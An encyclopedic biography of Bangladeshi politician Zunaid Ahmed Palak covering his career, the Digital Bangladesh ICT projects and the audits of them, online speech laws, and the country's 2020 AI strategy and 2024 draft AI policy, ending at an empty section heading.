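# Zunaid Ahmed Palak: Natore MP and Bangladesh's State Minister for ICT

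## From Singra to parliament and the ICT ministry, 1980 to 2014

Zunaid Ahmed Palak (born 17 May 1980) is a Bangladeshi lawyer and politician of the Awami League, Sheikh Hasina's party, which governed Bangladesh from January 2009 to August 2024. Throughout those years he sat in parliament for Natore-3, a largely rural constituency in the north-west. He won it for the fourth time in January 2024, with 135,688 votes to 43,019, according to The Daily Star's *Natore-3*. From January 2014 he was also state minister, a rank below full minister, for information and communication technology (ICT). He ran the government's digital programme for ten years, including its first attempts at a policy on artificial intelligence. He also spoke for the government on the internet shutdown of July 2024, when security forces used lethal force against student-led protests. Hasina's government fell on 5 August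 2024, and Palak has been in custody since that month. He faces cases over the killing of protesters and over his wealth, and has told a court that he had no part in the killings.

### The Awami League and Digital Bangladesh

After military rule ended in the early 1990s, Hasina and Khaleda Zia took turns as prime minister. Hasina, whose father Sheikh Mujibur Rahman led the country to independence in 1971, headed the Awami League. Khaleda headed the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), which often worked with the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami. Hasina governed from 1996 to 2001 and then lost to Khaleda. An unelected, military-backed caretaker government later ran the country for two years, until the Awami League won the election of 29 December 2008 in a landslide, as bdnews24.com's *49-member AL-led Cabinet takes charge* (2014) recounts.

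Hasina had presented the party's manifesto, "Charter for Change", earlier that month. She dedicated its long-term part, Vision 2021, to people who had registered to vote for the first time, and set its targets for the fiftieth anniversary of independence. Her five main promises concerned prices, corruption, electricity, poverty and good governance. The Daily Star's report of the launch, *Hasina rolls out AL's charter for change*, covers "Digital Bangladesh" in half a sentence.

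The detail came later. The General Economics Division's *Achieving Digital Bangladesh by 2021 and Beyond* (2021), a paper from the government's planning body, lists four priorities that Hasina set out as prime minister:

- training people for the work of the 21st century;
- connecting citizens;
- bringing public services to their doorsteps;
- using digital technology to make businesses and markets more productive.

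The United Nations lists the same four. Palak (2019), in *By 2030, Bangladesh will be the 24th largest economy*, gave a slightly different fourth aim, promoting the ICT industry. That is a narrower goal, since a country can increase its software exports without its farms or garment factories using much software. The government's draft *Strategic Priorities of Digital Bangladesh* (2011) had instead emphasized reducing poverty, and claimed that no country had ever built a development strategy on ICT for that purpose.

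### Singra

Palak comes from Teligram, a village in Singra, the upazila (sub-district) of Natore district that makes up the constituency. Much of Singra lies in the Chalan Beel, a wide wetland. His father, Faiz Uddin Ahmed, was general secretary of the Awami League in Singra and helped organise the 1971 war of independence around the Chalan Beel, according to Palak's official biography from the Bangladesh Computer Council, a government agency.

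The Daily Star's mid-2014 magazine profile, *CAN THE NEXT GENERATION GIVE US HOPE?*, instead describes him as a grassroots leader with "no political family background". Official biographers had a reason to stress a family link to 1971, which counts for a great deal in the Awami League. *Renowned personality*, a page from his home council, Sherkole Union Parishad, repeats the story about his father, but it follows the Computer Council's text so closely that it adds little independent support. Still, the father's party office is a specific claim that people in Singra could easily have contradicted. The Daily Star profile also covered young members whose fathers were nationally famous politicians, and the son of an upazila official may well have looked like an outsider beside them. Palak probably grew up in a small-town party family.

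He finished secondary school in Singra in 1995 and higher secondary studies in Rajshahi, the nearest big city, in 1997. He then returned home to attend Gol-e-Afroze Government College. According to the Computer Council, he passed up a famous institution to stand by his community. At the college he joined the Bangladesh Chhatra League, the student wing of the Awami League, and at 18 he was elected vice-president of the students' union. By 1999 he was general secretary of the Chhatra League in the upazila, according to the Daily Star profile. After his student years he joined the Singra Awami League as an ordinary member. The World Economic Forum's *Zunaid Ahmed Palak* dates the start of his political career to 1998, which is consistent with these accounts.

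He has degrees in political science and law from the National University. He practised in the district judge's court in Natore and later joined the Supreme Court bar. The World Economic Forum profile mentions only the Supreme Court, which probably overstates his legal career. In his affidavit for the 2008 election, one of several that Prothom Alo's *Zunaid Ahmed* reviewed, he reported a yearly income of Tk 118,000 (about $1,700 at the time) from rent, farming and legal work. He also declared movable assets of a little over Tk 200,000, a bigha of farmland (about a third of an acre), a smaller plot and an apartment.

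Those figures became the baseline for later arguments about his wealth, but candidates write these affidavits themselves. The Election Commission, the revenue authorities and the Anti-Corruption Commission could all check them, but none does, Iftekharuzzaman, the head of Transparency International Bangladesh, said in December 2023, according to The Business Standard's *10 MPs see wealth rise by 4000% to 243,000%*. A candidate who understated his property in 2008 would seem to have grown rich faster than he did.

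### The 2008 election and a first term in parliament

Jamaat and then the BNP held Natore-3 for about 17 years, from 1991 to 2008, and the Awami League twice came within 2,000 votes of taking it in that time. The Daily Star profile credits Palak with breaking a 30-year hold by the two parties, but the seat dates only from 1984, and its first member, in 1986, belonged to the Jatiya Party of the military ruler Hussein Muhammad Ershad. The table of election results leaves out the 1995 by-election and the short-lived parliament of February 1996.

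| Election | Awami League | Main rival | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 36,287 (34.3%) | Jamaat-e-Islami, 38,138 (36.0%) | 69.5% |
| June 1996 | 41,718 (34.5%) | BNP, 43,162 (35.7%) | 80.5% |
| 2001 | 78,848 (46.1%) | BNP, 88,071 (51.5%) | 87.4% |
| 2008 | 127,987 (61.1%) | BNP, 78,043 (37.2%) | 93.5% |
| 2014 | 80,688 (86.1%) | Workers Party, 13,027 (13.9%) | 37.9% |

Md. Shahjahan Ali stood for the Awami League in 1991, June 1996 and 2001, and lost each time. In 2008 the party nominated Palak, who was 28. He beat the sitting BNP member, Kazi Golam Morshed, by 49,944 votes. Morshed received about 10,000 fewer votes than in 2001, while the Awami League received about 49,000 more. It is hard to say how much Palak himself contributed to this result, because the party was winning by wide margins across the country.

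The official biographies mention only his nomination in 2008. According to another account, the party nominated him for a national election in 2006, "at the age of 36", but he turned 26 that year. Bangladesh also held no general election in 2006, and the one planned for January 2007 never took place.

Palak has long claimed to have been the youngest member of the new parliament, and Prothom Alo repeats this as fact. The claim is plausible, but neither the newspaper nor the official biographies compare his age with other members' ages. The claim also grew over time. The Computer Council's biography calls him the youngest member of the ninth parliament, which sat from 2009, while the website of Startup Bangladesh, the state venture capital company, calls him the youngest member Bangladesh has ever had. Bangladeshis can stand for parliament at 25, so the larger claim would need to be checked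 against every earlier parliament, and the company offers no such comparison.

From 2009 to 2013 he sat on the standing committee that oversaw the ministry responsible for ICT, which until December 2011 also covered science. He was also a member of the committee on private members' bills and co-convener of an all-party committee on climate change.

The Daily Star's *'Green office' planned in ICT ministry* reported in January 2010 that the committee wanted the ministry to build a zero-carbon office building as a pilot project. Palak told the newspaper after the committee's meeting that the building would release no carbon and that its recycled waste would supply energy. He and several other members had just seen such buildings on a trip to Karnataka and West Bengal, and he said the Indian software company Infosys was willing to help. At the same meeting, officials promised a laptop to each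 of the 345 members of parliament within two months.

In 2010 he ran a tree-planting campaign in his constituency and gave away more than 500,000 saplings, by the Computer Council's count. Hasina presented him with a national environment award for the campaign. In 2012, at 32 and still a backbencher, he joined the Awami League's central executive committee.

### The election of January 2014

The BNP and its 17 allies boycotted the election of 5 January 2014 because Hasina refused to hand over to a non-party caretaker government for the campaign, an arrangement parliament had abolished in 2011. In 153 of the 300 constituencies, only one candidate stood and took the seat without a ballot. More than half of the 91.9 million registered voters therefore had no chance to vote, according to The Daily Star's *5-party cabinet of 49*. The Awami League won 127 of its seats in this way. The Computer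 Council's biography calls the election "participatory", which is wrong for the country as a whole. The United States, Japan, Australia and Canada called for a new election with all parties taking part. Hasina answered that she did not bow to national or international pressure.

Natore-3 was one of the 147 constituencies where voting took place, so Palak, unlike most of his colleagues in the new government, had faced an opponent. Mizanur Rahman Mizan of the Workers Party, who had received 666 votes there in 2001, offered little competition. His party's leader, Rashed Khan Menon, joined Hasina's cabinet a week after the vote. Palak won 86.1 per cent of the vote, but he received some 47,000 fewer votes than in 2008, and turnout fell from 93.5 per cent to 37.9 per cent. His share of the vote is a poor measure of his popularity because the voters who had backed Morshed in 2008 had no candidate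 of their own.

### State minister

Hasina formed her new government on 12 January. Besides the prime minister, it had 29 full ministers, 17 state ministers and two deputy ministers. A state minister may work under a full minister or run part of a ministry. The Dhaka Tribune's *49-member cabinet sworn in, portfolios announced* (2014) lists Abdul Latif Siddique as full minister for posts, telecommunications and ICT, and Palak as state minister for ICT.

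Palak was 33 that day, not 34 as some accounts say; his birthday was four months away. The Computer Council calls him the youngest member of the cabinet at the time. The World Economic Forum calls him the youngest minister in the country's history in its profile, again without comparing his age with anyone else's.

ICT had been a separate ministry with a full minister since the end of 2011. On 10 February 2014, four weeks after Palak took his oath, the government merged it with posts and telecommunications, so his office was in one respect smaller than his predecessor's. The new ministry, under Siddique, had one division for posts and telecommunications and another for ICT, according to The Daily Star's *Telecom, ICT merged into single ministry*. Palak ran the ICT Division. The telephone and internet networks came under the posts and telecommunications division, which he did not take over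 until around the election of January 2024.

Siddique lost his cabinet post in October 2014 over remarks about the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh cabinet gets three new ministers, a state minister*. Hasina then ran the ministry herself until January 2018, so for more than three years the prime minister was the only full minister above Palak. In July 2015 she brought in Tarana Halim as a second state minister, for posts and telecommunications.

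The fourth person with a say was Hasina's son, Sajeeb Ahmed Wazed, known as Joy, an IT professional living in the United States. When Palak took office, Joy had no government post. He advised Hasina, as party leader, on ICT and promoted Digital Bangladesh in public. In September 2014 Siddique remarked that Joy was not part of the government, and the BNP was attacking Joy over a salary it alleged he drew. A circular of 17 November made him the prime minister's honorary, part-time ICT adviser, according to bdnews24.com's *Govt appoints Joy PM's adviser on ICT* (2014). He was to act on the prime minister's orders, under a provision of the government's Rules of Business cited in the Dhaka Tribune's *Joy appointed PM's honorary ICT adviser* (2014). The newspapers mention no division or budget of his own. Hasina reappointed him in January 2019, still without pay, according to the Dhaka Tribune's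 *Joy reappointed as PM's honorary ICT adviser*. He resigned in November 2023 ahead of the next election and returned to the post in January 2024, according to The Financial Express' *Sajeeb Wazed appointed PM's ICT adviser* (2024).

Joy's influence was plainly greater than his part-time advisory post suggests, though the evidence for how much greater is partisan. The Awami League web page *Sajeeb Wazed* credits him with a central part in introducing Digital Bangladesh and carrying it out. On his website, Palak described himself as leading the country's young people in ICT "under the guidance" of Joy. A junior minister had every reason to flatter the prime minister's son, and neither page ties Joy to a particular decision. But Palak did choose to present himself publicly as the junior partner. Prosecutors have since charged both men over the shutdown of July 2024, so the question of which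 man was responsible for what is now before the courts.

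## Running the ICT Division, 2014 to 2024

The ICT Division worked mainly through its agencies. The Bangladesh Computer Council ran broadband and training projects, and the Bangladesh Hi-Tech Park Authority built technology parks. The a2i programme, supported by the United Nations Development Programme, put government services online. From 2009 to 2024 the division took on 53 projects and 34 smaller programmes at a cost of Tk 25,000 crore, according to Prothom Alo's *Digitalisation*. A crore is ten million, so this was about $2 billion at the 2024 exchange rate. Bonik Barta's *Digital to Smart Bangladesh* (2024) puts the total at nearly Tk 29,000 crore. Both figures include the years before Palak and seem to count approved budgets, not money spent.

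In December 2022 Palak told Prothom Alo that the government had been 100 per cent successful in creating Digital Bangladesh. He had listed the results around 2020 in an interview with the journalist Jacopo Dettoni, *Minister for ICT hails Bangladesh's approach to Industry 4.0*. He said that the number of government websites had grown from 16 to 46,000, and that the government had created a million ICT jobs, put 600 services online and set up 8,000 school computer laboratories. Apart from the jobs figure, these numbers cover only what the government built and don't show how much people used it.

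### Hi-tech parks

The parks were supposed to attract technology companies with ready-made offices, tax holidays and duty-free imports. The largest is at Kaliakoir, north of Dhaka. In 2016 Palak said it would employ up to a million people within ten years. Eight years later, after about Tk 600 crore had been spent, 1,500 people worked there, according to The Daily Star's *IT parks drained away hefty funds*. The park in Sylhet had a target of 50,000 jobs and fewer than 100 workers. The one in Rajshahi cost Tk 335.5 crore and employed 500 people at most. The Rajshahi park's largest tenant had left its incubation centre, complaining of rainwater in the buildings, a lack of generators and tax breaks it never received.

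Palak's count of parks included many that did not yet exist. He told Dettoni that the government was building 28 and wanted 64, one for each district. By 2021, 39 were under construction, according to UNB's *All citizen services will be available online by 2025*, which also reported him saying that training and incubation centres already stood in all 64 districts. But in 2022, according to UNB's *Palak asks youths to be self-employed in IT sector*, he laid the foundation stone of the Dinajpur centre, a six-storey building costing about Tk 85 crore, and said the government was still setting up the centres. After his fall, Prothom Alo found that ten of the 92 planned facilities of all kinds were operating.

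The Bangladesh Hi-Tech Park Authority's *About BHTPA* web page claims more than 13,000 direct jobs by June 2020, without a breakdown by park. The Daily Star's later figures for Kaliakoir, Sylhet and Rajshahi add up to 2,100 at most. The World Bank's *Special Economic Zones in Bangladesh* (2021) reports over 41,000 jobs from a project that supported both economic zones and hi-tech parks. Economic zones also house ordinary factories, so that total doesn't show how many jobs were in the parks.

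The ten working facilities had cost Tk 1,473 crore, by The Daily Star's count, and another dozen on the way would cost about Tk 7,000 crore. The state auditor found six irregularities at the authority, with losses of Tk 50.58 crore over two financial years from 2019 to 2021. Some projects duplicated each other. Palak's constituency got a Tk 66 crore training centre less than 30 kilometres from a similar one in Natore town. It was also due to get a project worth over Tk 150 crore that included a small stadium and a cinema. People familiar with the plan told the newspaper these were for Palak's political events. Officials at the authority said he named parks after Hasina and her relatives to speed up approval and discourage scrutiny.

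### Training and the million jobs

Palak's claim of a million jobs is his hardest to support. By about early 2024 he was speaking of two million people employed over 15 years, according to BSS's *Over 10 lakh job opportunities to be created in next 5-year*. The best outside evidence comes from a project funded mostly by the World Bank. The roughly $110 million project aimed to create 30,000 direct jobs, according to The Financial Express' *ICT project to create 30,000 direct jobs* (2014). When it ended in June 2019, it had trained 33,564 people. Jobs in IT and IT-enabled services had risen from 12,000 in 2013 to 47,000, according to The Business Standard's *Bangladesh ahead of target in e-governance*. The World Bank's completion report, *Bangladesh*, rates the outcome as satisfactory.

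So the project did well by its own measure, but 47,000 is less than a twentieth of a million. Palak may have been counting freelancers and other work outside IT companies, but he gave no breakdown to check this against.

Training schemes that the government funded itself have a poorer record. In 2014 the division launched the Learning and Earning Development Project, with a budget of Tk 320 crore, to prepare young people for online freelance work. In 2020 the government's project evaluators, the Implementation Monitoring and Evaluation Division, surveyed 500 trainees, who said the training was not enough, Prothom Alo reports. The evaluators also criticised the trainers, the equipment and the internet connections. The Awami League was in power at the time, so these findings are hard to dismiss as an attack by its opponents. According to *New ICT projects look foredoomed like forerunners* in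 The Financial Express, the evaluators also found that vendors had collected payment without delivering proper training, and that laptops had gone to people who were not trainees.

In 2022, the World Bank promised $295 million for a larger project, which was meant to create 100,000 jobs and save the government $300 million through greater efficiency. The Financial Express reports that the bank later cut its loan to $146.64 million because of irregularities and slow progress.

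In 2019 Palak expected ICT exports to grow from nearly $1 billion to $5 billion by 2021, but in 2021 he set the same $5 billion target for 2025. Farhana A Rahman, a former vice-president of the software industry's trade association, told Prothom Alo that exports had not reached even $1 billion.

### School computer laboratories

The school laboratories were named after Sheikh Russel, Hasina's youngest brother. Palak wanted to add 10,000 within five years to the first 8,000. Many schools had nobody to teach in the laboratories. Bonik Barta reported that Bangladesh had 14,712 ICT teachers for 11.33 million ICT students. It also found neglected equipment and rural laboratories that stayed shut all year.

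A later government task force also found many laboratories out of use because they lacked maintenance, equipment or a connection. Independent assessments found no measurable gain in learning, according to Capital FM's *Govt white paper exposes corruption, political capture behind Digital Bangladesh drive*. The laboratories' cost is less clear, since Dhaka Tribune's *White paper reveals 15 years of mismanagement in Bangladesh's ICT sector* gives a combined figure of Tk 4,211 crore for several initiatives, including the laboratories and films about Hasina's father.

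### The government portal and online services

The 46,000 websites belong to the National Portal, which gives every government office, down to the rural councils, a site with the same design. Palak's division shared responsibility for the portal. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists it as a project of the Prime Minister's Office that ran from 2007 to 2016 and produced over 25,000 sites.

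In 2021 The Financial Express' *National portal incorporates over 51,500 websites, works as information gateway* gave a higher count than Palak's, and in January 2026 Jago News' *After 11 years, 36,400 govt websites face major upgrade* gave a lower one. Dhaka Mail's *Bangladesh National Portal Launched* (2026) may explain the difference, as it reports nearly 52,000 connected offices but only about 35,500 websites on the upgraded platform. All these figures come from government sources, and none verifies the starting figure of 16. Jago News also found that the sites' software dated from 2014 and that many pages still named officials who had left years earlier.

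Online services are a better test, and their record is mixed. In a midterm evaluation of a2i, Rahman, Osman and Sahan (2022) counted 3.3 million users of myGov, the main service platform, by June 2022. Those users had made 2.4 million applications, of which offices had resolved more than 2.2 million. The evaluators also credit myGov and a telephone helpline with saving citizens over 12 billion workdays, which is not believable because it amounts to about 70 days for every person in Bangladesh.

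In 2021 Palak promised that all public and private services would be online by 2025. For *Establishing Effective and Accountable E-Governance to Strengthen Local Government Institutions*, Ahmed and Sharmin (2026) asked women across the country how services worked in practice. Only 31.9 per cent said they had completed the whole process online. For another 38 per cent, just the form was online, and 7.5 per cent had to do everything in person for a service the government listed as electronic. The survey took place two years after Palak left office, so his successors share responsibility for the results.

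Bangladesh climbed in the United Nations e-government ranking from 150th in 2014 to 102nd in 2024, according to Ahmed and Sharmin's table. Prothom Alo puts it 100th in 2024, just behind India and Sri Lanka and well ahead of Pakistan. But the score for online services, the part closest to the ICT Division's work, peaked at 0.78 in 2018 and was 0.74 in 2024. Over the same six years, the score for telecommunications infrastructure rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Most of the improvement after 2018 therefore came from better networks, which were mainly the responsibility of the ministry's other division.

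### Start-ups, games and a payment system

The division's main start-up project, iDEA, began in 2016 with Tk 443 crore. The Hi-Tech Park Authority later started a Tk 353 crore project with the same stated goals. Palak told Dettoni that Bangladeshi start-ups had attracted $200 million of foreign investment in four years, but he did not say how much went to companies the division had helped.

iDEA spent some of its money on projects that had little to do with new companies. It spent about Tk 18 crore on a website called "Hasina and Friends", which the head of a Bangladeshi jobs site said should have cost Tk 1 to 2 crore, according to Prothom Alo's *Wasteful projects in the name of Digital Bangladesh*. It spent another Tk 44 crore on Binimoy, a system for moving money between banks and mobile wallets. Binimoy launched in 2022 and was not operating when officials reviewed it. In January 2025,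 the governor of the central bank alleged that a shell company owned by Hasina's son Joy had run it.

A separate Tk 330 crore project paid vendors to produce 164 mobile games and 102 apps. Most are no longer in use.

### The review of 21 projects

On 28 August 2024, three weeks after Hasina fell from power, the interim government set up a 12-member committee under Mahbubur Rahman, an additional secretary in the ICT Division. The committee reviewed 21 finished and unfinished projects for items that were unnecessary, overpriced or outside the division's remit. It estimated that removing them could save Tk 6,981 crore. According to Prothom Alo, three projects account for almost all of that sum.

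| Project | Budget, Tk crore | Possible saving, Tk crore | Committee's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband connections, 2021 | 5,923 | 4,075 | Not the division's job; no signed loan from China |
| Digital government and economy, 2022 | 2,541 | 1,357 | Arbitrary spending plans |
| IT parks in 12 districts, 2017 | 1,846 | 1,340 | At least four parks unjustified |

In a December 2024 headline, The Business Standard rounded the total of Tk 6,981 crore to Tk 7,000 crore and reported that the money "can be saved". Others have since wrongly written that the review found embezzlement on that scale. The division had spent just over Tk 5,000 crore of the 21 projects' combined budget of Tk 19,020 crore, so Tk 6,981 crore could not have been stolen from it.

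The committee found waste in money already spent. Eight training centres had six storeys where two would have been enough, at an extra cost of Tk 110 crore. The committee estimated that about Tk 146 crore was wasted on games, apps, animations and virtual-reality films. It also described the purchase of 70 acres in Shibchar for a technology institute, at a cost of about Tk 200 crore, as misappropriation of public funds. The division sent the report to the Anti-Corruption Commission, which has a separate case against Palak over his personal wealth.

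Prothom Alo reports that five ministers and state ministers ran the division between 2009 and 2024. But every project for which it gives a start date began in 2016 or later, under Palak. The article includes no response from him or his party.

### The white paper of January 2026

A second, broader official inquiry, by a task force under the economist M Niaz Asadullah, examined 52 projects and more than 600,000 government tenders. It concluded that Digital Bangladesh had been largely "an architecture of political slogan", Capital FM reports. The task force found that agencies had bought some equipment at two to four times the world price, and that official accounts of progress relied on unverified or inflated figures for exports, jobs and savings. It also sharply criticised the projects that took fibre to rural councils, which it said had handed long-term income to two private companies.

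The interim government had an interest in discrediting its predecessor, but the task force said its aim was reform, not revenge. The task force's findings on parks and training largely match what the state auditor, the government's evaluators and reporters found separately. Its broader charge of political capture depends more on its own judgment.

The ICT Division published the white paper on 8 January 2026 and took it off its website within days. Hasan reports in *Govt takes down ICT white paper from official website* that the division's secretary blamed the file's size. A telecommunications white paper about five times as long stayed online. Transparency International Bangladesh asked whether the government was protecting people implicated in the ICT white paper.

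### Speech laws and personal data

The division was also responsible for laws on what people could publish online. The Digital Security Act, which parliament passed in September 2018, set prison terms for defamation, hurting religious feelings and "propaganda" against the 1971 war or Hasina's father. It also let police make arrests without a warrant. Mustafa Jabbar, the full minister above Palak since that January, took the bill through parliament.

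Newspaper editors objected to nine of its sections. The government answered that it needed the law to fight digital crime and did not mean to restrict the press. The authorities used the law against opposition leaders, journalists and ordinary users, and many people began to censor themselves. The writer Mushtaq Ahmed died in prison in February 2021 after nine months' detention under the act. The law minister, Anisul Huq, conceded some misuse.

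Palak had a more direct part in the Cyber Security Act, which replaced it. He moved the bill, and parliament passed it in September 2023. HBKU's *Country Profile Bangladesh* lists the new act as repealing the 2018 act. The new law punished defamation with a fine instead of prison and shortened other sentences, which the government presented as its answer to misuse of the old one. Amnesty International and many journalists replied that most of the old offences remained. Police could still arrest people without a warrant.

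Two months before that vote, the news site TechCrunch reported that a government website was exposing the names, telephone numbers and national identity numbers of millions of citizens. A foreign security researcher, Viktor Markopoulos, had found the data by accident. Palak said that nobody had hacked the site and that its own technical weakness had left the data open. He added that those responsible could not avoid blame. The site belonged to the office that registers births and deaths, which was outside his division. But the division did include the government's computer emergency response team, and Markopoulos said he had written to the team and got no answer.

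### Elections and Smart Bangladesh

In March 2016, the World Economic Forum chose Palak for Young Global Leaders, its programme for people under 40. He kept his seat in the election of 30 December 2018. The BNP took part this time, but the Awami League and its allies won nearly every constituency, and the opposition accused them of stuffing ballot boxes the night before. The result is therefore a poor guide to Palak's support in Singra. He won his fourth term on 7 January 2024, in an election the BNP boycotted.

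Hasina introduced the government's new slogan, "Smart Bangladesh", in a speech on 12 December 2022, according to LSE's *Smart Bangladesh What About Smart Politics and Smart Thinking* (2023). Palak had used the phrase that May, at a conference held by the Chinese company Huawei. He said there that Digital Bangladesh was complete and that the next goal was an innovative, knowledge-based economy by 2041, with income per person rising from $2,594 to $12,500, UNB reported. These targets covered the whole economy and were well beyond what an ICT ministry could deliver. The division had published a strategy for artificial intelligence in 2020, and a draft policy followed in 2024.

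The Awami League put Smart Bangladesh in its manifesto for the 2024 election. When Hasina's new government took office on 11 January, Palak was responsible for posts and telecommunications as well as ICT.

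## Artificial intelligence: the 2020 strategy, the 2024 draft policy and what followed

Bangladesh's first plan for artificial intelligence (AI) was the ICT Division's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Bangladesh* (March 2020), with the slogan "AI for Innovative Bangladesh". It has seven priority sectors: public services, manufacturing, agriculture, transport, education and skills, finance and trade, and health. It lists possible uses for each, such as forecasting crop diseases or detecting bank fraud. Its five-year roadmap has steps on research, training, data, law, start-ups and industry, with a lead ministry for each step.

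Much of the strategy is about jobs. Bangladeshi manufacturers relied on imported machinery and local labour, and the division feared that a crowded country of mostly low-skilled workers would struggle once machines did more of the work. It wanted Bangladeshi engineers to design the machines at home, and it called the 1 per cent import duty on machinery "very harmful" because the duty gave companies no incentive to create skilled jobs in the country. For workers who lost their jobs, it suggested apprenticeships, subsidised training and small loans. The division also cited a World Economic Forum forecast of 133 million new jobs against 75 million lost by 2022, but that forecast was not about Bangladesh and could not show whether a country that depends on garment factories would gain or lose jobs.

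The strategy set two numerical targets for the next five years, to train 50,000 people in new technologies and to support 1,000 AI start-ups. The division counted only about 1,000 digital start-ups of any kind in Bangladesh at the end of 2018, with about 200 more opening each year. At that pace, every start-up opened over the five years would have had to be an AI company to meet the target. The strategy had no budget. It listed a national AI budget among the things the country still needed, next to an annex on other governments' spending.

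The section on AI safety is a single sentence, which defines the subject as avoiding accidents and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems and proposes no measures. A note on types of AI says machines may "in near future" surpass humans in every way and work without people, perhaps on the instructions of another AI, but the division drew no conclusion from this. It did plan guidelines giving people a right to an explanation of decisions made by algorithms. The text also shows signs of hasty editing. Its opening definition of AI mentions "psychological errands" and "basic leadership", apparently meaning cognitive tasks and decision-making.

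Policy Magazine's *Bangladesh's AI Moment* concludes that almost none of the 2020 roadmap materialised, partly because of political upheaval but more because no institution had made a binding commitment to it. In November 2025 the ICT Division, UNESCO and UNDP published the *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*. According to Policy Magazine, it found scattered data systems, outdated curricula, too few AI processors and almost no teaching of AI ethics. The roadmap had covered data, computing power and curricula, and its five years had ended. Palak lost office in August 2024, before the end of the roadmap's last stage (2024 to 2025), so his successors share some of the responsibility. A personal data law, also on the roadmap, came only in 2025, from the interim government.

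### The draft policy of 2024

In early 2024 the division published a draft National AI Policy. Digital Mahbub, a private website, has a partly condensed version. Its principles and sectors closely match those listed in The Business Standard's *Draft by Sept to enact law checking AI misuse* (2024), so it is probably faithful on the main points.

The draft's stated vision was to make Bangladesh a pioneer in AI and to use the technology to build Smart Bangladesh. It had six principles:

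- fair and equal access to AI for all citizens;
- openness about the use of data, and clear responsibility for it;
- systems that are safe and hard to misuse;
- low carbon emissions;
- cooperation at home and abroad;
- respect for human rights, with human oversight "where necessary".

Most of the text lists uses for AI in ten groups of sectors. Some are modest, such as scheduling buses or monitoring livestock health, but others would directly affect people's rights. It proposes that courts use AI to predict case outcomes and give judges legal recommendations, and that lenders use it for credit scoring.

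They also planned to use AI for "national security, intelligence, and surveillance", including analysing surveillance feeds to identify targets and raise alerts. A separate item proposed combining data from different sources to spot "emerging trends which may have negative implications". The draft did not define such trends, so a government could easily have counted a protest movement among them. A corporate lawyer wrote in The Daily Star's *An Overview of Bangladesh National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2024* that the policy gave no details on defence or national security. The condensed text contains nothing on military use, but it does cover national security.

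The ICT Division was to set up a National Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence, which the draft described as independent, according to The Daily Star's *Govt drafts AI policy to tap its potential, tackle concerns*. The centre would coordinate AI projects, measure their social and economic effects, and audit whether they followed the rules, so it would have both promoted and policed the same projects. A high-level advisory council would guide the work in each sector, and a monitoring committee would oversee ethical conduct in government and business.

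The draft policy called for human oversight, fallback plans for system failures, records of the data and algorithms used, and checks before the government bought a system. It also called for valid consent for the use of personal data, and for people to be able to understand and challenge an AI system's decisions. But the condensed text has no list of forbidden uses and no clause on who must pay when a system causes harm. It mentions "high-risk AI" without defining it, and does not mention job losses, which had worried the division in 2020.

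A new national strategy, updated every two years, was to set out the legal details and include ethics guidelines, which the 2020 strategy had already promised.

The draft also called for AI research centres in every public and private university. The Daily Star discussed the government's plans alongside the International Monetary Fund's index of readiness for AI, on which Bangladesh scored 0.38, India 0.49 and Pakistan 0.37. Developed countries scored at least 0.7.

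### Palak on the planned AI law

On 4 April 2024 Palak chaired a meeting in Dhaka about a separate AI law. Anisul Huq, the law minister, said the government aimed to have a draft by September and that the draft should follow the policy. Palak named four priorities for the law: regulation, innovation, facilitation and collaboration. The Business Standard reported that he called the risk of misuse everyone's main concern and said the law would protect citizens from unethical uses of AI while encouraging innovation.

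His main example was deepfakes, meaning realistic fake audio or video made with AI. "Many crimes are taking place by using deepfake voice or video content", he said. The newspaper also reported that a video showing a newly built ICT park as an abandoned building turned out to be a deepfake, but it did not name the park or say who examined the video. Reporters later described empty space and leaking buildings at some parks. Real footage of those parks would also have embarrassed Palak, so the deepfake claim needs better evidence than the report provides.

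Palak also asked for more public awareness of AI abuse. All the dangers he was quoted as describing that day came from people misusing AI. His reported remarks did not cover job losses, elections or the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI. The 2020 strategy's note on machines surpassing humans came closer to the subject of losing control, but the ICT Division published it as a description of AI, not as a warning from its minister.

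Others at the meeting wanted the law to fit with those of the United States, the European Union and other major powers. About 26 people from industry and academia gave their views. Huq warned against regulating so heavily that the country lost the benefits of AI.

### Objections to the draft and the law

The day before the meeting, Transparency International Bangladesh and the free-expression organisation Article 19 issued a joint statement. They welcomed the government's decision to draft a policy but objected that it had involved no civil rights group in the drafting or review, DigiBanglaTech (2024) reported. They said the drafters had relied mainly on other countries' experience and had not clearly discussed what the policy would mean for Bangladeshi citizens. They asked for a timetable for reviewing the draft and for seats for rights experts on the advisory council.

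The two groups' most specific complaint was that almost every member of the planned council, including its chair, would represent a government body. Digital Mahbub leaves out the annex that listed the members, so this point depends on the groups' reading of it. They also singled out clause 4.2.6, on AI surveillance. This is almost certainly the plan to analyse surveillance feeds, which is the sixth item under the draft's second sector. A council made up almost entirely of officials would have been poorly placed to restrain government surveillance.

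The ICT Division had invited "relevant parties" to the meeting of 4 April, which at least partly answered the complaint about consultation. But The Business Standard describes the 26 speakers as representatives of industry and academia and mentions no rights group. Its report contains no reply from Palak or Huq on the council or on surveillance.

Shahed Alam, a barrister and telecom expert, had the opposite worry. In The Daily Star's *We need to act on AI now*, he called the draft policy "an excellent template" but argued that an AI law was premature because Bangladesh had too little experience with AI to know what to allow and what to forbid. He said penalties would scare off developers and hurt start-ups, which lack the resources of global platforms. He pointed out that only the European Union had passed an AI act, while Britain, Singapore, Japan and Australia relied on existing laws or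 voluntary guidance.

Huq's warning about heavy regulation shows that the government shared some of this concern. Alam also had good reason to be wary of new penalties, since the authorities had used the Digital Security Act against journalists and ordinary users. His case is weaker for the state's own use of AI. Public agencies were to be among the main users of AI under the draft, and voluntary guidance would give citizens little protection against a police force or a tax office. Alam did include surveillance and personal data among the subjects a law or policy should cover.

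Other critics found the draft insufficiently detailed. The corporate lawyer in The Daily Star found no real guidance on organised cybercrime, such as the theft of money from Bangladesh's central bank. In 2025 Amio Galib Chowdhury, a graduate researcher in Texas, argued in The Daily Star's *National AI Policy must address vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence* that the draft opposed bias without explaining how to prevent it. Chowdhury wanted rules on the diversity of training data, because a medical system trained on patients in rich countries may work badly for Bangladeshis.

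### The interim government's draft

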